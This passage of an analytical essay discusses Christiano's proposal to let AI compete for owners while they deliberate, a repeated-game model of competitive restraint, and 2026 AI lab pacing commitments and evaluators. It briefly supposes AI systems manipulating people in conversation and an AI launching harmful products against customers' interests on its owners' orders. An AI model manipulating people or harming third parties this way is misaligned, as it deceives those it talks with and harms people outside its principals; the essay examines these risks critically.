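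In the company's case, an AI would run the business while the board took up to ten years, without pressure from the rival, to decide how much year ten should count. But the AI would still have to decide this year whether to launch. The company would lose 60 if it held back while its rival launched, so an AI with orders to keep the company strong would launch, and customers' trust would be gone by the time the board reached a view. Christiano wants the AIs to shield their owners from the harmful effects of competition, but this would not protect the customers, who are not owners. His scheme works much better when companies compete for money, which the board can later spend however it decides, than when competing itself does the harm.

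### Keeping up without a final goal

An AI can compete on behalf of an undecided board only if it can compete well without knowing how its gains will be used. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* implies that it can. He states it as a claim about unaligned AI: for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning anything useful for many ends, such as money.

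The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, so both would win, which is impossible.

To see why the assumption matters, suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor, who divides the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would expect to keep 99 percent.

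Impatience disturbs the symmetry. Christiano's simplest fix is to count only people's long-term preferences. People who care less than average about the long term then make up a smaller share, which may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. Wei Dai called this "too glib". People might wish on reflection that they had cared much more, and by then they could have lost much of the future's value to that advantage. A 10 percent board has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it spends its earnings while it deliberates and then decides that year ten matters, it will have little left to act on that decision.

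### Where competition gets back in

Christiano admits that the separation would be incomplete. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also gives them a chance to manipulate, and AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in text. Fear of manipulation gives Alice and Bob each a reason to become smarter quickly, even though both would rather go slowly. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and either might come back hostile. Christiano isn't sure the problem has a clean solution.

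Talking slowly has another drawback. Before Alice and Bob know who will win, both would gladly promise to treat each other with respect. If their AIs settle the contest before they finish talking, the winner no longer needs the promise. They might quickly agree on something minimal, such as not looking at the result until they have a fuller agreement, though Christiano concedes that his ideas here are "pretty weird".

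One commenter raised the more basic difficulty that, in a complicated enough contest, the owner may not know what they want the AI to do, and the AI may be unable to infer it. Suppose the rival releases a video feed that adjusts to each customer's mood. The board has never considered whether that is acceptable, so its AI has to ask, and an answer that arrives in ten years is useless. Rivals gain by doing things nobody anticipated, so such questions would keep coming, and the board would again have to think on its competitor's timetable. The board could tell the AI to refuse to do anything the board hasn't considered, but then the company would lose customers every time the rival tried something new.

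### Whether people think well without rivals

Competition also punishes bad thinking. A community that reasons poorly tends to lose ground to communities that reason better, and a company that misleads its customers tends to lose some of them. If an AI compensated for every such loss, a board could hold a foolish view indefinitely. Christiano finds this "scary", though he still favours separating deliberation from competition. He suggests that careful people would look for choices that would have hurt them badly in open competition and ask whether they still endorse those choices. He fears that most people need outside pressure to keep them honest. Safer forms of competition might provide some of that pressure, as when states compete to be good places to live.

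Wei Dai thinks competition may be the main reason today's standards of reasoning are widespread. In his account, they came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, the standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people use beliefs, like clothes, to signal things about themselves. He expects the loss from bad deliberation to be easily more than 50 percent of the future's potential value.

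Christiano guesses that we would lose 10 percent of the future's value to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent to hard ones. He thinks competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition therefore saves roughly 5 percent of the future's value, which one might reasonably give up for clearer thought. If Dai is right about how much good reasoning depends on competition, we could lose far more by removing it.

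Neither Christiano nor Dai has the data to settle this. Christiano sees little evidence of permanent backsliding. Dai replies that nobody can observe the far future, and he points to what he considers severe backsliding today on both sides of American politics. They disagree mainly about whether people eventually abandon bad ideas that they have talked themselves into. Christiano's largest worry about the easy failures is that AI could let people lock in a mistaken view before they abandon it, so he leans toward restricting some kinds of binding commitment. For instance, a board that uses a 10 percent rate might not be allowed to order its AI to apply that rate forever.

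Deliberation also takes time. Christiano had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but he conceded to another commenter that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that people would first reach some agreements quickly, so that those who moved slowly would not fall far behind. Rivals would therefore probably need some agreement even if AI systems competed for them.

### When restraint can enforce itself

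If the two companies choose only once, both launch. Suppose instead that the choice comes up every year with a new feature, and neither company expects a final year. Each company's policy is to hold back until the other has launched, and then to launch every year. If both follow this policy, each gets 0 a year. A company that breaks it by launching first gets 48.4 that year and −11.6 in every later year.

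Let $\delta$ be how much a company values next year's result compared with the same result this year. Breaking the policy doesn't pay if

$$48.4 - 11.6\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \le 0, \qquad \text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \frac{48.4}{60} \approx 0.81$$

The 3 percent company has a $\delta$ of 0.97, so it can hold back without a contract, provided its rival is similar. The 10 percent company would break the arrangement, even though its $\delta$ of 0.91 looks sufficient. The threat of launching every year wouldn't deter it, because it values a joint launch at 42.2 and would prefer that punishment to holding back.

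Even a board with present bias would hold back. On launch day it values launching alone at about 93 and each later joint launch at about −7 before yearly discounting. It therefore holds back if $\delta$ is at least 0.93, and its 3 percent rate implies a $\delta$ of 0.97. By itself this board would have launched, but here the losses from many years of joint launches outweigh the gain from launching alone once.

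The threat is weaker if the contest may end soon. If a 3 percent company thinks the chance of somebody winning outright is more than about 17 percent each year, it will take its 48.4 now. The threat also works only if the rival notices the breach. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a company that breaks the policy keeps launching every year until its rival finds out.

| Years before the rival finds out | Lowest $\delta$ that still deters a breach |
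|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The company with the 3 percent discount rate would keep to the policy even if a breach could stay hidden for seven years. If it also thinks the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, its $\delta$ falls to 0.87, and it would keep to the policy only if a breach would be discovered within the first year.

Under permanent retaliation, one false report of a launch would end the restraint for good. Launching every year also remains a stable outcome, so although patience makes restraint possible, each company still needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

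### What AI advisers could add

If a board asks an HCH tree whether to launch this year, the tree will answer yes, as it would for a one-off choice, unless some copy notices that the choice will recur. In a debate, the side arguing for holding back has every reason to point this out. Taking the recurrence into account could change the answer to no for a patient board, without changing anything the board cares about. This is one of the few ways more thought alone could ease the competitive trap, though the rival's board has to reach the same conclusion.

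Advisers could also help write the agreement. A company that has promised not to launch a feature might release it under another name, or call it a trial and give it to half its customers. Debaters could compete to find such loopholes before anyone signs, but the company could use the same debaters to find more afterwards. Dai complained that almost nobody was studying how to write and enforce agreements of this kind, including the basic question of what counts as manipulation.

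Amplification may help most with checking compliance. Thousands of assistants could each read a small part of a company's release records and report anything odd, which would cost far less than a team of human auditors. If that cut the time to discovery from five years to one, the required $\delta$ would fall from 0.96 to 0.81. But the assistants can read only the records the company hands over, and the rival has no reason to trust assistants the company trained.

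### What AI companies said and did in 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026 about how fast to make their models more capable. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should go more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic and co-wrote the early papers on amplification and debate. There are no agreed figures for what is at stake, so this part of the section follows his standard and uses "short-termism" to mean improving models faster than safety work can keep up.

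His plan separates what a company can do alone from what depends on others. Anthropic committed on its own to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who get much the same access as employees and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Common limits on the pace of progress need other companies to take part, and some forms also need government support because they are "legally challenging". Governments would have to negotiate a slowdown that includes authoritarian states.

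Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should slow its pace. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes his promise to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that Amodei was right. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the day as the four biggest labs endorsing slower development, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's promise about evaluators was the only new commitment in the two replies.

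On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. But *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Anthropic went further, taking two steps that did not depend on what its rivals did. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown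 in AI Development* (2026) notes that these will make up some of the lost time.

Amodei asks for much more when everyone has to comply. He wants Congress to impose a 60- to 90-day waiting period on all frontier companies and to let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. A patient company that fears its rivals would probably do a little alone and ask for more from everyone. But a company might also wait 14 days just to try the method out, so we can't tell from the difference how much competition held Anthropic back.

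OpenAI's proposal of 30 November depends more on others. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* says that OpenAI did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests tracking intelligence by how accurately a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate this differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Breaches of a pact based on that measure would be hard to detect.

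The law may also be an obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down together might count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The two companies in the repeated game can avoid this problem in theory, since each only responds to what the other has done, but in practice they would probably have to talk about what counts as a launch.

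A company's support for a common rule is weaker evidence of patience here than in the two-company game, because the rule might not burden every company equally. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan while smaller companies cannot. An impatient company might support a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, so we can't tell from public support for regulation whether a company is patient.

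### Can anyone see the restraint?

Anthropic's delay would be hard for a rival to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is decent evidence that the delay was real, but it doesn't show how long the company would have waited anyway.

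Embedded evaluators could supply better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the labs have not given them full employee-like access. Companies have intellectual property to protect, and giving outsiders that much access is expensive and annoying. Any agreement between rivals would face the same difficulty, since the records that best prove compliance may be the ones a company least wants to share.

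Tech Trenches reports that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. A conditional promise can work between two patient companies that can watch each other, but when there are many companies, a single refusal releases all the others from their promises.

Amodei also hopes that good behaviour will spread without a pact. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In the two-company game, this amounts to a reward for holding back. If a reputation for caution were worth more than 48.4, each company would do best to hold back whatever its rival did. It is unclear whether the reputation is worth that much. Amodei wrote in October that by holding its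 Mythos model back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the later delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

The steps taken so far are also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks his model somewhat understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The 60-to-90-day period that Amodei wants for all companies would delay it by about two months. The model's uncertainty is wide, but these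 figures suggest that a rule for all companies would cause several times as much delay as the present voluntary one.

Even that rule would bind only American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and would keep building at a slower pace.
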